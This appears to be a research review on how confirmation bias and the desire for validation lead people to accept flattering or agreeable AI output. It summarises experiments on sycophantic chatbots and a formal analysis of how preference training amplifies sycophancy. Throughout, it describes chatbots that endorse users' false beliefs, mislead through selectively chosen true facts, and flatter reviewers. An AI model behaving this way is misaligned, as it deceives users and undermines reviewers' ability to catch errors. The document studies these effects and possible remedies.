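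In their model, a person starts with some evidence $d_0$, picks a hypothesis in proportion to how plausible it seems, and tells the chatbot. The chatbot replies with an example $d_1$ that fits the chosen hypothesis. The person takes it for a fresh sample from the world and updates accordingly. Averaged over the hypotheses the person might pick and the examples the chatbot might give, the result for any hypothesis $h$ is

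$$\mathbb{E}\left[p(h \mid d_0, d_1)\right] = p(h \mid d_0).$$

The examples reflect what the person already expected, so on average the person learns nothing from them. A large group of such people would be right no more often after the conversation than before. But an individual who keeps naming the same hypothesis receives one fitting example after another and becomes steadily more certain of it, even though the person in this model has no confirmation bias.

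Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people recruited online, using a version of Wason's puzzle in which the rule was that all three numbers must be even. Over three rounds, each participant stated a guess, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and got a new sequence from a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The researchers varied how the chatbot chose the sequences. Four of their five conditions bear directly on the model:

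| Sequences the chatbot gave | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Chosen to break the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Chosen to fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Chosen by the chatbot without special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

The ordinary chatbot had about the same effect as one instructed to confirm people's guesses. Participants who got random sequences found the rule five times as often as those who used the ordinary chatbot. Random sequences also seem to have helped more than sequences chosen to contradict people's guesses. The difference in success between sequences chosen to fit a guess and those chosen to contradict it could be due to chance, but the difference in confidence was far too large for that.

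All the sequences in this experiment obeyed the true rule, so the chatbot misled people without giving any false examples. However, the puzzle was abstract, little was at stake, and participants were looking for an answer rather than checking one. A clerk who checks output against the source table also has evidence that the chatbot didn't select.

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated much longer conversations in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. The user starts undecided between two possibilities and states an opinion in each of 100 rounds. Each time, the chatbot has two relevant facts. It either reports one at random or, with a set probability, gives whatever answer most supports the user's opinion, inventing it if necessary. The researchers counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false possibility in 10,000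 conversations at each setting. This happened more often than with an impartial chatbot even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, and it happened half the time when every reply was.

Forbidding the chatbot to invent facts reduced the problem but didn't remove it, because the chatbot could still choose which truths to mention. Warning the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic also helped, because a warned user can notice a suspicious run of agreement and discount it. The warning worked best against a chatbot that flattered constantly. But Chandra and colleagues found that a chatbot restricted to true statements misled warned users more effectively than one that could lie, probably because selective truths are harder to detect.

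The remaining risk for a warned user is small in absolute terms. By the rules of probability, a user who starts out 50% sure and has the right model of the chatbot can become 99% sure of a falsehood in at most about 1 conversation in 99, averaged over the degrees of sycophancy the user considers possible. Real people are unlikely to have the right model, but they usually have other sources of information, which the simulated user lacks, so we can't tell from the simulation how often a real reviewer would go wrong.

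### Reviewers who share a view with the work

In an experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), 48 students, half in favour of capital punishment and half against, read about one study suggesting that it deters murder and another suggesting that it doesn't. Each side found the study that supported its view more convincing. Nickerson cites the experiment as evidence that people with opposing views can examine the same material and each become more convinced of their own view.

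It is less clear that the students were unreasonable. Someone with good grounds for a belief should be somewhat suspicious of a study that contradicts it, just as a physicist should suspect a faulty cable before giving up on relativity. Becoming more extreme after reading evidence that is mixed overall is harder to defend. The students also weren't checking work for mistakes, so the experiment isn't direct evidence of how many errors they would have approved.

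Journal referees check work for mistakes. Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, asked 75 of them to assess manuscripts that described the same experimental procedure but reported different results. The referees were much harsher on manuscripts whose results contradicted their own theoretical views. The procedure was identical, so the quality of the method can't explain the difference. But a referee can rate a manuscript poorly without finding an error in it, and the experiment doesn't give a false acceptance rate.

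A later experiment by Emerson and colleagues comes closer. According to EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary from an association of science editors, 210 referees for two orthopaedics journals assessed a report of a clinical trial that came in two versions, differing only in whether the trial had found a difference between treatments. Referees gave the identical methods higher marks in the version that reported a difference, and they detected fewer errors in it. So a welcome result seems to have made people worse at spotting mistakes, or less inclined to look for them.

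However, the referees may not have believed beforehand that the treatments differed. They may have preferred a paper with something to report, which would be a bias towards interesting results rather than towards their own beliefs. The effect may also be smaller than these experiments suggest. Discover Magazine describes a later field experiment on peer review, whose researchers registered their plans in advance, and notes that the few earlier studies with similar designs generally found larger effects.

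### Officials who follow advice selectively

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) separated the source of advice from its content in three Dutch experiments. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert. In the first experiment, with 605 participants, people were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, so there was no sign of automation bias.

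The second experiment, with 904 participants, also varied the teacher's ethnic background. People were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this tendency to follow advice that fits a stereotype "selective adherence". Again it made no significant difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert, which suggests that people were responding to what the advice said.

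The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found no selective adherence, which shows that it isn't inevitable. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent scandal over Dutch authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefit cases had made officials more alert to the danger. They may be right, but the experiment can't rule out the simpler explanation that civil servants are less prone to this bias than other people.

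Dutch police officers behaved more as the theory predicts. In *'Just like I thought'* (2023), researchers tested officers with a realistic mock system for predicting crime, and the officers trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their professional intuition. Explaining the recommendations did not change their trust. The researchers point out that officers who follow only what they already think can reject a faulty recommendation, but will also reject a sound one that could have corrected their prejudices. A system trying to get wrong output approved would meet the officers' scepticism only where that output contradicted their intuition.

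### False confirmation among pathologists

The most direct attempt to measure false confirmation in experts uses the experiment described earlier, in which 28 pathology experts estimated tumour-cell percentages first alone and later with an AI system's help. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) examines cases in which the expert's first estimate, the AI's estimate and the expert's final estimate all erred in the same direction, and the final estimate was off by more than five percentage points.

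In these cases, for each extra percentage point between the expert's original estimate and the AI's, the final estimate was about 0.61 points further from the AI's. Experts may have preferred advice close to their own view, but an expert who always moved 39% of the way towards the AI's estimate, however far away it was, would produce the same slope.

Rosbach and colleagues recognised the problem and ran a second analysis. They compared how much weight experts gave to their own estimate and to the AI's when the two were within 15 points and when they were further apart. In the 78 close cases, where the AI's estimate was wrong in the same way as the expert's, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.60 and the expert's own had 0.25. In the other 139 cases, the weights were 0.43 and 0.47. Experts were also more confident in the close cases, at 3.87 on a five-point scale compared with 3.24.

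This is better evidence, since an expert with fixed weights wouldn't show the change. But when two estimates are close, many different weightings give nearly the same answer, so the weights in those cases are hard to determine. The AI also did very well on about half of the images and often badly on the rest, so it was sensible to discount a suggestion that seemed far off. Finally, the analysis included only cases that ended in error. It left out experts who received false confirmation and still reached the right answer, so it can't show how often false confirmation succeeds.

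Rosbach and colleagues expected time pressure to strengthen confirmation bias, because people in a hurry tend to fall back on what they already believe. Instead, the slope fell from 0.65 without a countdown to 0.56 with one, and they concluded that time pressure seemed to weaken the bias. They report no test of whether that difference could be due to chance. The drop also may not reflect a change in confirmation bias, because an expert who relies more on the AI across the board will automatically have a lower slope, and overall reliance on the AI did rise under the countdown. The researchers themselves suggest that time pressure may just have replaced one bias with another.

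Their paper also describes a study by Rosenbacke in which medical professionals assessed the risk of recurring ear infections with an AI's help. Almost none changed a wrong diagnosis once the AI had confirmed it, and these cases made up two-thirds of all the errors in the study. But they had made those mistakes before seeing the AI's answer, so the AI is responsible only for the ones they would otherwise have corrected.

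### Agreement and contradiction in self-diagnosis

In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) directly varied whether a supposed AI agreed with people's judgments. Their 81 participants read short descriptions of patients' symptoms, chose one of three diagnoses, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. A voice presented as an AI symptom checker then agreed with them in half of the cases and contradicted them in the other half, and they chose again. Each participant judged eight cases, for a total of 648 decisions.

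Participants changed their diagnosis 45.7% of the time when the voice contradicted them and 1.2% of the time when it agreed. Whether the voice sounded human or mechanical made no detectable difference, although participants found the human-sounding one warmer and more trustworthy. Participants were often willing to give up their first opinion, and Röthlingshöfer and colleagues acknowledge that deference to the machine could explain both percentages.

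They base their case for confirmation bias partly on participants' confidence, which rose by 0.96 points on average after the AI agreed with them and fell by only 0.09 after it contradicted them. They argue that someone who weighed both kinds of evidence equally would have lost about as much confidence as they gained. But many participants switched to the AI's diagnosis after it contradicted them, so they were rating their confidence in a different answer. The reviewer from the earlier example, who starts at 60%, should be 86% confident after an independent system agrees. If the system disagrees, the reviewer should switch sides and be 73% confident in the opposite answer. An unbiased reviewer's confidence would therefore rise in both cases, and by more after agreement.

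The participants who kept their diagnosis after the AI contradicted it are more informative. Their confidence fell by 0.36 points, much less than the average rise after agreement. An unbiased person who is already fairly sure should lose more confidence from disagreement than they gain from agreement. If they start at 90% and the system is right 80% of the time, its agreement should add about 7 percentage points and its disagreement should subtract about 21. However, the participants who kept their diagnosis were probably those who already thought least of the AI, while the rise after agreement is an average over everyone. The result therefore suggests confirmation bias but doesn't establish it.

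The experiment can't provide a false acceptance rate either, because the researchers, who aren't doctors, never scored any diagnosis as right or wrong. Most participants were under 35, and they were judging invented patients rather than themselves. Everyone also chose a diagnosis before hearing the AI, which may have made them more attached to their answers than a reviewer who sees the output first.

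Participants also took an average of 2.7 seconds to make their final choice after the AI agreed with them, and 6.0 seconds after it contradicted them. Part of that difference is natural, since agreement gives people less to think about. But when the AI repeats a reviewer's mistake, the time before the final choice may be the reviewer's last chance to notice it.

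## The desire for validation: approving output that approves of the reviewer

The desire to have one's work and opinions affirmed, like confirmation bias, can make a clerk too willing to approve a figure that matches the clerk's own estimate. Confirmation bias protects a belief, such as the belief that emissions fell last year, whereas the desire for validation protects the clerk's self-image, for example as a good estimator of emissions.

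Confirmation bias and the desire for validation usually favor the same output, but not always. Suppose a clerk thinks their own estimate from last month was careless, and the software calls it careful. Confirmation bias would make the clerk doubt the compliment because it contradicts what they believe, but a clerk who wants validation may gladly accept it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from personal advice. If someone says "I think I did something wrong" and a chatbot replies "You did what's right for you", the reply contradicts the person's claim but still affirms the person.

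The desire for validation differs from confirmation bias in practice, though one could treat it as confirmation bias about oneself, since a good opinion of one's own work is also a belief. Suppose a firm gives the figure to a second clerk, who also expects emissions to have fallen but had no part in the estimate. The shared expectation can still bias the check, but the second clerk has no pride in the estimate to protect.

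### Agreement, praise and silence about old mistakes

Output can affirm a reviewer by agreeing with a view they have stated, praising their work or judgement, or not revealing that an earlier approval was a mistake. For example, a clerk might tell the software that a company's emissions should be about 40,000 tonnes and get back a figure of 40,000. The software might add that the clerk's estimate was impressively close. Or it might repeat an error the clerk approved last year, so that this year's figures don't reveal it.

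Agreement can be evidence that the reviewer is right, as long as the system reached its answer independently. But praise for the clerk's eye for detail is not evidence about emissions, so a clerk who checks less carefully because of it is making a mistake, however reliable the software is. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun, 2025) also treats a chatbot's complimentary manner and its habit of adapting to the user's stance as separate parts of sycophancy.

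An AI that stays silent about an old mistake could influence even a clerk who dislikes compliments, because the silence doesn't look like flattery. If the clerk has approved the same wrong method every month since January, rejecting it in June means admitting that five earlier sets of figures need redoing, and each approval makes the error more embarrassing to notice.

Affirmation does no harm when the output is right. If the software warmly thanks the clerk for a question and then gives the correct figure, the clerk should approve it. Warmth is a problem only if it makes the clerk more willing to approve wrong figures, and some evidence suggests that manner alone has little influence. Cheng and colleagues gave some participants advice in a friendly, human-like style and others advice in a neutral, machine-like style. How participants judged their own behaviour depended on whether the advice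 took their side, while the style made no detectable difference.

A reviewer who has stated no view gives the system nothing to agree with. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), students fixed faulty machine-learning programs with help from either an agreeable chatbot or a corrective one. In pilot tests, the two chatbots behaved much alike when some people asked open questions, such as what was wrong with the code, that revealed little about their own beliefs. But the system can still praise a reviewer who states no view, or leave old mistakes unmentioned. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as implicit approval, so a reviewer may feel affirmed even by a reply that takes no side.

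Some corrections flatter the person they correct. In one example from Bo and colleagues, the corrective chatbot calls the student's suggestion a great idea, then tries to correct the misconceptions in it. There may be good reason to soften corrections this way. The American Accounting Association describes an experiment in which 219 working people played a manager in a dispute with an auditor over the value of old stock. When the auditor was more sceptical than they had expected, they felt more negative towards the auditor, which made them less cooperative. It therefore matters whether a compliment accompanies a correction or replaces one, since a compliment is not in itself a sign that a system is hiding an error.

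### Referees and citations of their own work

Researchers' careers depend partly on how often others cite them, so a paper that cites a referee's work both flatters and benefits that referee. In *Cite-seeing and Reviewing*, Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2022) examined whether referees at two conferences, ICML 2020 in machine learning and EC 2021 in economics and computation, gave higher scores to papers that cited them. Authors and referees did not know each other's identities.

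Stelmakh and colleagues compared the scores that cited and uncited referees gave to the same paper, because papers that cite nobody on the panel may be off-topic. They also adjusted for the referees' expertise, seniority and interest in reviewing the paper, since cited referees are more likely to be experts, who may be stricter or more lenient than other people. An uncited referee could also have a legitimate complaint if the paper should have discussed the referee's work. The researchers removed such cases from two of their three analyses, and estimated that they made up about 5% of the uncited referees' reviews in the third, the ICML regression.

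| Conference and method | Papers | Extra score from a cited referee | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| EC 2021, regression | 283 | 0.23 on a 5-point scale | 0.06 to 0.40 |
| ICML 2020, regression | 1,031 | 0.16 on a 6-point scale | 0.05 to 0.27 |
| ICML 2020, matched pairs | 60 | 0.42 on a 6-point scale | 0.10 to 0.73 |

If roughly one cited referee in four gave an extra point, the average increase would be 0.23 points. An extra point from one referee improved a paper's position in the ranking by 11% on average, so citing a referee would improve it by about 2.5%. Both conferences accepted about a fifth of submissions, so this could determine whether a paper close to the cut-off was accepted, but it would not get a bad paper accepted.

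The study can't show that vanity was the cause. A referee may favour a paper that builds on their work because they believe the work is correct, which would be confirmation bias. Cited referees may also be more lenient for some reason the study didn't account for. The scores, like the ratings in Mahoney's experiment, don't measure how many errors the referees missed.

In a larger study, *Are peer reviewers influenced by their work being cited?*, Barnett analysed 37,332 reviews from four journals that publish every version of an article along with its reviews, and again compared referees of the same article. For first versions, referees whose work was cited approved 46% of the time and uncited referees 51%, a difference that could be due to chance. For later versions, the rates were 60% and 48%, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

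A citation may help only in a later version because by then the authors may have added it at the referee's request. Barnett looked at 441 cases in which the first version did not cite the referee and the referee's report mentioned their own work. Referees approved 92% of the second versions that cited them and 76% of those that didn't. Barnett concludes that some referees treat peer review as a transaction.

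That may be true of some, but authors who add a requested citation have probably made the other requested changes too, so their second version may simply be better. This comparison did not match referees of the same article, and Barnett had not planned it in advance. Referees who recommended other people's work were also less likely to approve, so many of the requests were probably about real gaps in the article.

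The two studies disagree about whether citing a referee's work unprompted affects the review. Stelmakh and colleagues used only first-round scores and found an effect, whereas Barnett found none in the first round. The journals in Barnett's study publish their reviews, which might make referees more careful about seeming to return a favour. Any effect of these unrequested citations is small. Referees may respond more strongly when authors take their advice to cite them, which affirms their judgement as well as their published work.

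### Auditors and flattering clients

Auditors check a company's accounts and propose adjustments where the figures look wrong. The company's managers often want the adjustments to be small, so they have a motive to flatter the auditor. *The Effects of Ingratiation and Client Incentive on Auditor Judgment* (Robertson, 2010) reports that auditors felt more positive towards clients who flattered them. But auditors were more likely to comply with flattering clients who had little incentive to influence them than with those who had a strong incentive.

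One explanation is that auditors discount a compliment when they can see what the client stands to gain from it. If so, software might flatter more effectively than a person, because few clerks would suspect a program of wanting its figures approved.

Doing what auditors ask seems to work better than flattering them. Messier, Robertson and Simon (2015) studied less experienced auditors in *The effects of client management concessions and ingratiation attempts on auditors' trust*. When a manager gave way on one possible adjustment, the auditors trusted the manager more and proposed smaller adjustments overall. Flattery added only marginally to their trust, and only when the manager had given way first. However, the auditors were no more likely to propose adjustments that would let the company meet analysts' profit forecasts.

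The auditors' trust may have been rational, because a manager who readily admits one mistake may be less likely to hide others. The same inference is riskier with an AI system. A clerk who corrects a figure may take the software's immediate acceptance as a sign of honesty, but a system that agrees with everyone would have accepted a wrong correction just as quickly.

Praise doesn't always make reviewers more lax. *The effect of performance feedback and client importance* reports an experiment with 71 auditors, using a task where the consequences affected the auditors themselves. Those who received positive feedback on their performance judged more ethically than those who received negative feedback. Every auditor received one kind of feedback or the other, so the difference could be because criticism made people behave worse, rather than because praise made them behave better.

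### Flattery from computers and chatbots

People respond to a computer's compliments even when they know the compliments are empty. Fogg and Nass (1997), in *Silicon sycophants*, had 41 people work on a task with a computer that gave them sincere praise, flattery or plain feedback. The flattery group knew that the praise did not depend on their work, but they still felt better, rated their own performance higher and thought more of the computer than the plain feedback group did. Their reactions were similar to those of the people who got sincere praise, although groups of about 14 are too small to rule out a moderate difference. The experiment measured feelings and opinions, so it doesn't show that flattered people accept more mistakes.

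Chatbots affirm people far more often than other people do. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 language models, including GPT-4o and others now out of date, on three sets of questions and statements. For general requests for advice, they counted how often replies that clearly took a position endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. Human replies did so 39% of the time.

News reports disagree about how much more often the models endorsed users than people did. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes a model as 49 percent more likely than a human to affirm the user. If that were a relative increase over the human rate of 39%, the models would have endorsed the user about 58% of the time. But The Decoder, describing the chart in the paper, puts even the lowest-scoring model at 77%, 38 percentage points above the human rate.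 The paper's average increase for these requests, 48, must therefore also be in percentage points, which means the average model endorsed the user about 87% of the time, more than twice as often as people did.

Cheng and colleagues also collected 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, choosing only posts whose writers forum users had judged to be in the wrong. The models still took the writer's side in 51% of cases. This is the closest the study comes to counting wrong answers, though the forum's verdicts are opinions rather than facts that can be checked.

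Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then tested the effects of such affirmation. In two, participants imagined being in one of these disputes and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. Those who talked to the affirming chatbot ended up about one point more convinced that they had been right, on a seven-point scale, and half a point less willing to make amends.

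Participants also rated the affirming replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, and in the imagined disputes and live chats they rated their trust in the affirming system 6 to 9% higher. If affirmation makes a clerk reviewing the software's output trust it more, and that trust makes the clerk check less, the desire for validation would increase automation bias. The experiments establish only the first step, and the increase in trust was modest.

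The experiments also compared endorsement only with criticism and had no neutral condition, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from endorsement raising trust and how much from criticism lowering it. A clerk is more likely to choose between software that gives compliments and software that gives no feedback, and the difference in trust there could be smaller.

In the imagined disputes, participants who considered the adviser more objective were more strongly affected by its endorsement, which fits the auditors' suspicion of motivated clients. Telling participants that the advice came from an AI system rather than a person lowered their trust in it, but the endorsement influenced their judgement of their own behaviour just as much.

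People also find it hard to recognise affirmation as bias. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) describes three experiments in which agreeable chatbots raised people's ratings of themselves on desirable traits. Participants viewed those chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. If a firm asked reviewers to report biased output, reviewers who reacted this way would report the system that challenged them.

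*맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article, describes an experiment by Hall and Hart (2026) in which 438 people each chose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One was instructed to validate their views, one was instructed to challenge them, and one was a popular model with its default behaviour. People liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed talking to it more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, and they wrote longer and more developed replies.

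People liked the default chatbot about as much as the validating one and put about as much thought into their replies to it. Batista and Griffiths found the same pattern in their number puzzle, where an ordinary chatbot misled people about as much as one instructed to confirm their guesses. So a firm that uses an ordinary chatbot may get a validating one without asking for it. However, Hall and Hart's participants had only one conversation each, and longer replies don't prove better thinking, because people write more to defend themselves when they meet disagreement.

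### Debugging with an agreeable chatbot

The experiment by Bo and colleagues comes closest to measuring missed errors, because the researchers planted the errors themselves. The 24 participants were undergraduates who knew only the basics of machine learning. Each worked on two short programs, one that predicted people's incomes and one that predicted wine quality, and each program contained four faults. One fault in the income program was training data with ten times as many examples of one group as of the other.

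The students first wrote down what they thought was wrong with the program, then had 10 to 15 minutes to improve it with a chatbot's help. Every student used the agreeable chatbot for one program and the corrective chatbot for the other. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1 and received a list of the student's apparent misconceptions, which another model had drawn up with access to the solutions. Only the agreeable chatbot had instructions to validate the student's beliefs. The corrective one tended to correct the misconceptions without being told to.

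With the corrective chatbot, students closed an average of 49.29% of the performance gap between the faulty program and a fully repaired one. With the agreeable chatbot, they closed 4.78%, which is indistinguishable from no improvement. Results varied widely between students, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

Students spent 47.4% of their time with the agreeable chatbot over-relying on unhelpful advice, compared with 3% with the corrective one. Bo and colleagues describe these figures as shares of interactions, although they calculated them from time spent. In one case, a student asked a question based on a misconception and received code unrelated to the real fault. The student took this as a sign of being on the right track and spent several more turns trying to get the code to run.

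Bo and colleagues counted a stretch of work as over-reliance only if the student's question contained a misconception, the chatbot confirmed it, and the student acted on the reply. A chatbot that corrects misconceptions rarely confirms them, so much of the gap between these percentages comes from how the researchers built the two chatbots. The percentages are therefore not false acceptance rates, which would measure the share of the chatbot's wrong confirmations that students accepted.

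The experiment also can't distinguish the appeal of validation from the effect of bad advice. When questions contained a misconception, the agreeable chatbot's answers were usually less accurate as well as more flattering. Students relied on the two chatbots about equally often overall, and much of what they accepted from the corrective one contradicted their own ideas. If a wish for agreement had driven their decisions, they would probably have relied less on the corrective chatbot. They may simply have followed whichever chatbot they had, like the doctors who followed planted errors.

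There were exceptions. The corrective chatbot told one student that the income program was overfitting (fitting its training data too closely to work well on new data). The student refused to believe it and later marked the chatbot down as unreliable. This looks more like confirmation bias than a wish for praise, though it could be both.

The students' beliefs changed much as their programs did. Before and after each task, they rated how sure they were that each of 12 statements about the program was true or false. The corrective chatbot made them less sure of their wrong beliefs, whereas the agreeable one had no reliable effect on them. This is closer to leaving misconceptions uncorrected, although Bo and colleagues describe it as reinforcing them. The number of correct beliefs did not differ reliably between the two chatbots. The harm to students' confidence was smaller among those who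 used chatbots often.

Most students did not realise what was happening. In interviews, 17 of the 24 (71%) mentioned no difference related to agreeableness. Five of those 17 mentioned other differences, such as tone or the depth of the explanations, and the remaining 12 said the chatbots seemed the same. Some students blamed themselves for the agreeable chatbot's poor help, saying they had asked uninformed questions or had not asked for alternatives, and a clerk who reacts like this won't report a fault in the software.

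Students rated the two chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, so the agreeable one did not gain the extra trust that Cheng and colleagues found. With only 24 students, the study could easily have missed a difference of 6 to 9%. Several students also said that an overly agreeable tone in everyday chatbots made them suspicious, which suggests that obvious flattery can backfire.

### From taking advice to checking output

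Nobody in the chatbot experiments had the job of checking output before someone else used it. Many participants were considering real or imagined personal disputes or relationship problems, where people may partly want reassurance, and the students were learning a task. A clerk who checks emissions figures has less of a personal stake in the answer and a clear duty to find mistakes, and both should weaken the effect of a compliment. Referees and auditors have that duty, but the compliments they received came from people, and the studies measured scores, approvals and proposed adjustments rather than missed errors. None of the experiments tested whether reviewers overlook an error to avoid reopening an earlier approval.

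A direct test would show reviewers the same figures with and without a compliment, including some wrong figures that contradict the reviewer's own estimate. If the compliment led reviewers to approve more of the wrong figures, confirmation bias could not be the reason, because it would push them to reject those figures.

The test would also need many correct figures, to show whether a compliment makes reviewers more lenient or worse at telling correct figures from incorrect ones. Measuring overall accuracy would not be enough, because extra leniency can raise it while letting more errors through.

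## How training on human approval rewards agreement

People's liking for agreement can affect a chatbot's output through preference training, before any reviewer sees it. Suppose a user writes that a company's emissions fell last year, when they actually rose. One answer goes along with the mistake and another corrects it. If raters choose the agreeable answer 62% of the time, the reward model learns to score it about 0.5 higher than the correction, and the chatbot then learns to go along with such mistakes more often.

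The chatbot doesn't need to want approval to exploit people's bias. Training selected for output that wins approval because of that bias, though the system does not represent exploiting it as a goal.

### When training increases agreement with mistakes

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the exact condition under which training has this effect. They measure sycophancy by how often a model endorses a user's false belief. Take a collection of prompts $\mathcal{D}_{\text{false}}$ that each state or imply a false belief, and let $A(x,y)$ be 1 if answer $y$ endorses the belief in prompt $x$ and 0 if it doesn't. The sycophancy of a model $\pi$ is then

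$$S(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{false}}}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[A(x,y)\right],$$

the average probability that it endorses the false belief. This excludes mistakes that a model makes without any hint from the user, and it also excludes compliments.

If RLHF optimizes perfectly, the trained model gives each answer the probability

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z_\beta(x)}.$$

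Here $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the optimization, which is higher when the penalty for moving away from the starting model is smaller. Training multiplies each answer's old probability by $e^{\beta r}$, and dividing by $Z_\beta$ makes the probabilities add up to one again. For any prompt with a false belief, it follows that

$$\text{change in endorsement} = \frac{\text{Cov}_{\text{base}}\left(A,\, e^{\beta r}\right)}{Z_\beta(x)}.$$

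Since $Z_\beta$ is always positive, training makes the model endorse the false belief more often exactly when endorsement and the exponentiated reward are positively correlated among the starting model's answers. Whether an answer is true affects this change only if the reward reflects it. Across a set of prompts, sycophancy rises exactly when the average change in endorsement is positive.

The formula becomes simpler if we sort the answers into those that endorse the belief and those that don't. Let $p$ be the starting model's probability of endorsing it, $m_1$ the average of $e^{\beta r}$ among endorsing answers, and $m_0$ the average among the others. Then

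$$\text{change in endorsement} = \frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0},$$

so endorsement rises whenever $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$.

Suppose that 30% of the time, a model endorses the claim that emissions fell. Endorsing the claim earns a reward of 1.0, and correcting it earns 0.5. At an optimization strength of 2, $m_1$ is $e^2$, or about 7.39, and $m_0$ is $e^1$, or about 2.72. The change is $0.3 \times 0.7 \times 4.67 / 4.12$, or about 0.24, so the endorsement rate rises from 30% to about 54%.

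The same rewards have much less effect on a model that almost never endorses the claim to begin with, because $p(1-p)$ is then close to zero. Training can only make answers more likely in proportion to how likely they already were:

| Endorsement before training | After training at strength 2 | After training at strength 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 54% | 98% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 60% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 13% |

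Shapira and colleagues say that a model's confidence in its knowledge effectively eliminates the amplification. The last column shows that this depends on how hard developers optimize. A model that endorses a falsehood once in a hundred answers is fairly safe at optimization strength 2 but not at strength 10.

### How raters' choices create the reward gap

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the difference in score between two answers is the logarithm of the odds that a rater chooses one over the other. Shapira and colleagues average this over all pairs of an endorsing answer $y_1$ and a correcting answer $y_0$:

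$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_0}\left[\ln \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right].$$

If the formula describes raters correctly and the reward model has unlimited data, $B$ equals the difference in average reward between endorsing and correcting. When optimization is weak, a positive $B$ means training increases endorsement. If the formula is only approximate, the conclusion still holds as long as $B$ is large compared with the error.

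When optimization is stronger, the average reward can wrongly predict whether training increases endorsement. Suppose four in five endorsing answers are plausible and beat a correction 65% of the time, while the rest are so silly that they win only 2% of the time. The silly answers pull the average reward for endorsing about 0.28 below that for correcting, so very weak optimization would reduce endorsement slightly. But at strength 2, training almost eliminates the silly answers and makes the plausible ones more common, and endorsement rises from 30% to about 54%, as in the original example.

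Raters may prefer an agreeable answer because it seems kinder, even if they don't share the user's belief. Or they may share the belief, in which case the wrong answer looks right to them. Shapira and colleagues suspect that this second cause makes the bias stronger when people rate answers to their own prompts, but they did not test this.

### How often reward models favour the mistake

To find out how common reward gaps are, Shapira and colleagues used prompts in which a user suggests an answer or challenges one the chatbot has given. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds that the answer is probably yes. For each prompt, they had an AI model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that were factually accurate, and scored all 128 with public reward models trained on human choices.

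The endorsing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, and this share was similar for three reward models of very different sizes. On the other prompts, the scores favoured correction, so optimizing for them should make a model less sycophantic. The instructions to endorse or correct may also have changed the style of the answers, so some of the gap could come from a preference for an encouraging or assertive tone.

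Shapira and colleagues then tested whether the gap predicts how optimization changes sycophancy. They had a second model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy increased on prompts where the reward favoured endorsement and decreased on the others. This was partly bound to happen, since they used the same reward model to measure the gap and pick the answers. But the prediction could still have failed, because they measured the gap on one model's answers and selected from another's. They also compared a model before and after RLHF and found it more sycophantic afterwards.

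### A penalty on agreement

The remedy that Shapira and colleagues propose is to subtract a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward whenever the model endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that prevents training from increasing endorsement is

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}.$$

In the emissions example this is 0.5, which cancels the advantage that raters gave the agreeable answer, so endorsement stays at 30%. The resulting model is the closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced among all models no more sycophantic than the starting one. The method is appealing because it gives up as little as possible of what training was meant to achieve, but it doesn't remove the sycophancy the starting model already had.

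Using the penalty requires detecting agreement, which is difficult when a user only hints at a belief or an answer supports it through selective facts. A model could also learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. And developers would have to know which beliefs are false, or they would penalize the model for agreeing with users who are right. Shapira and colleagues prove that their penalty is optimal but do not test it themselves. They point to a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman, in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy.

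### What raters actually reward

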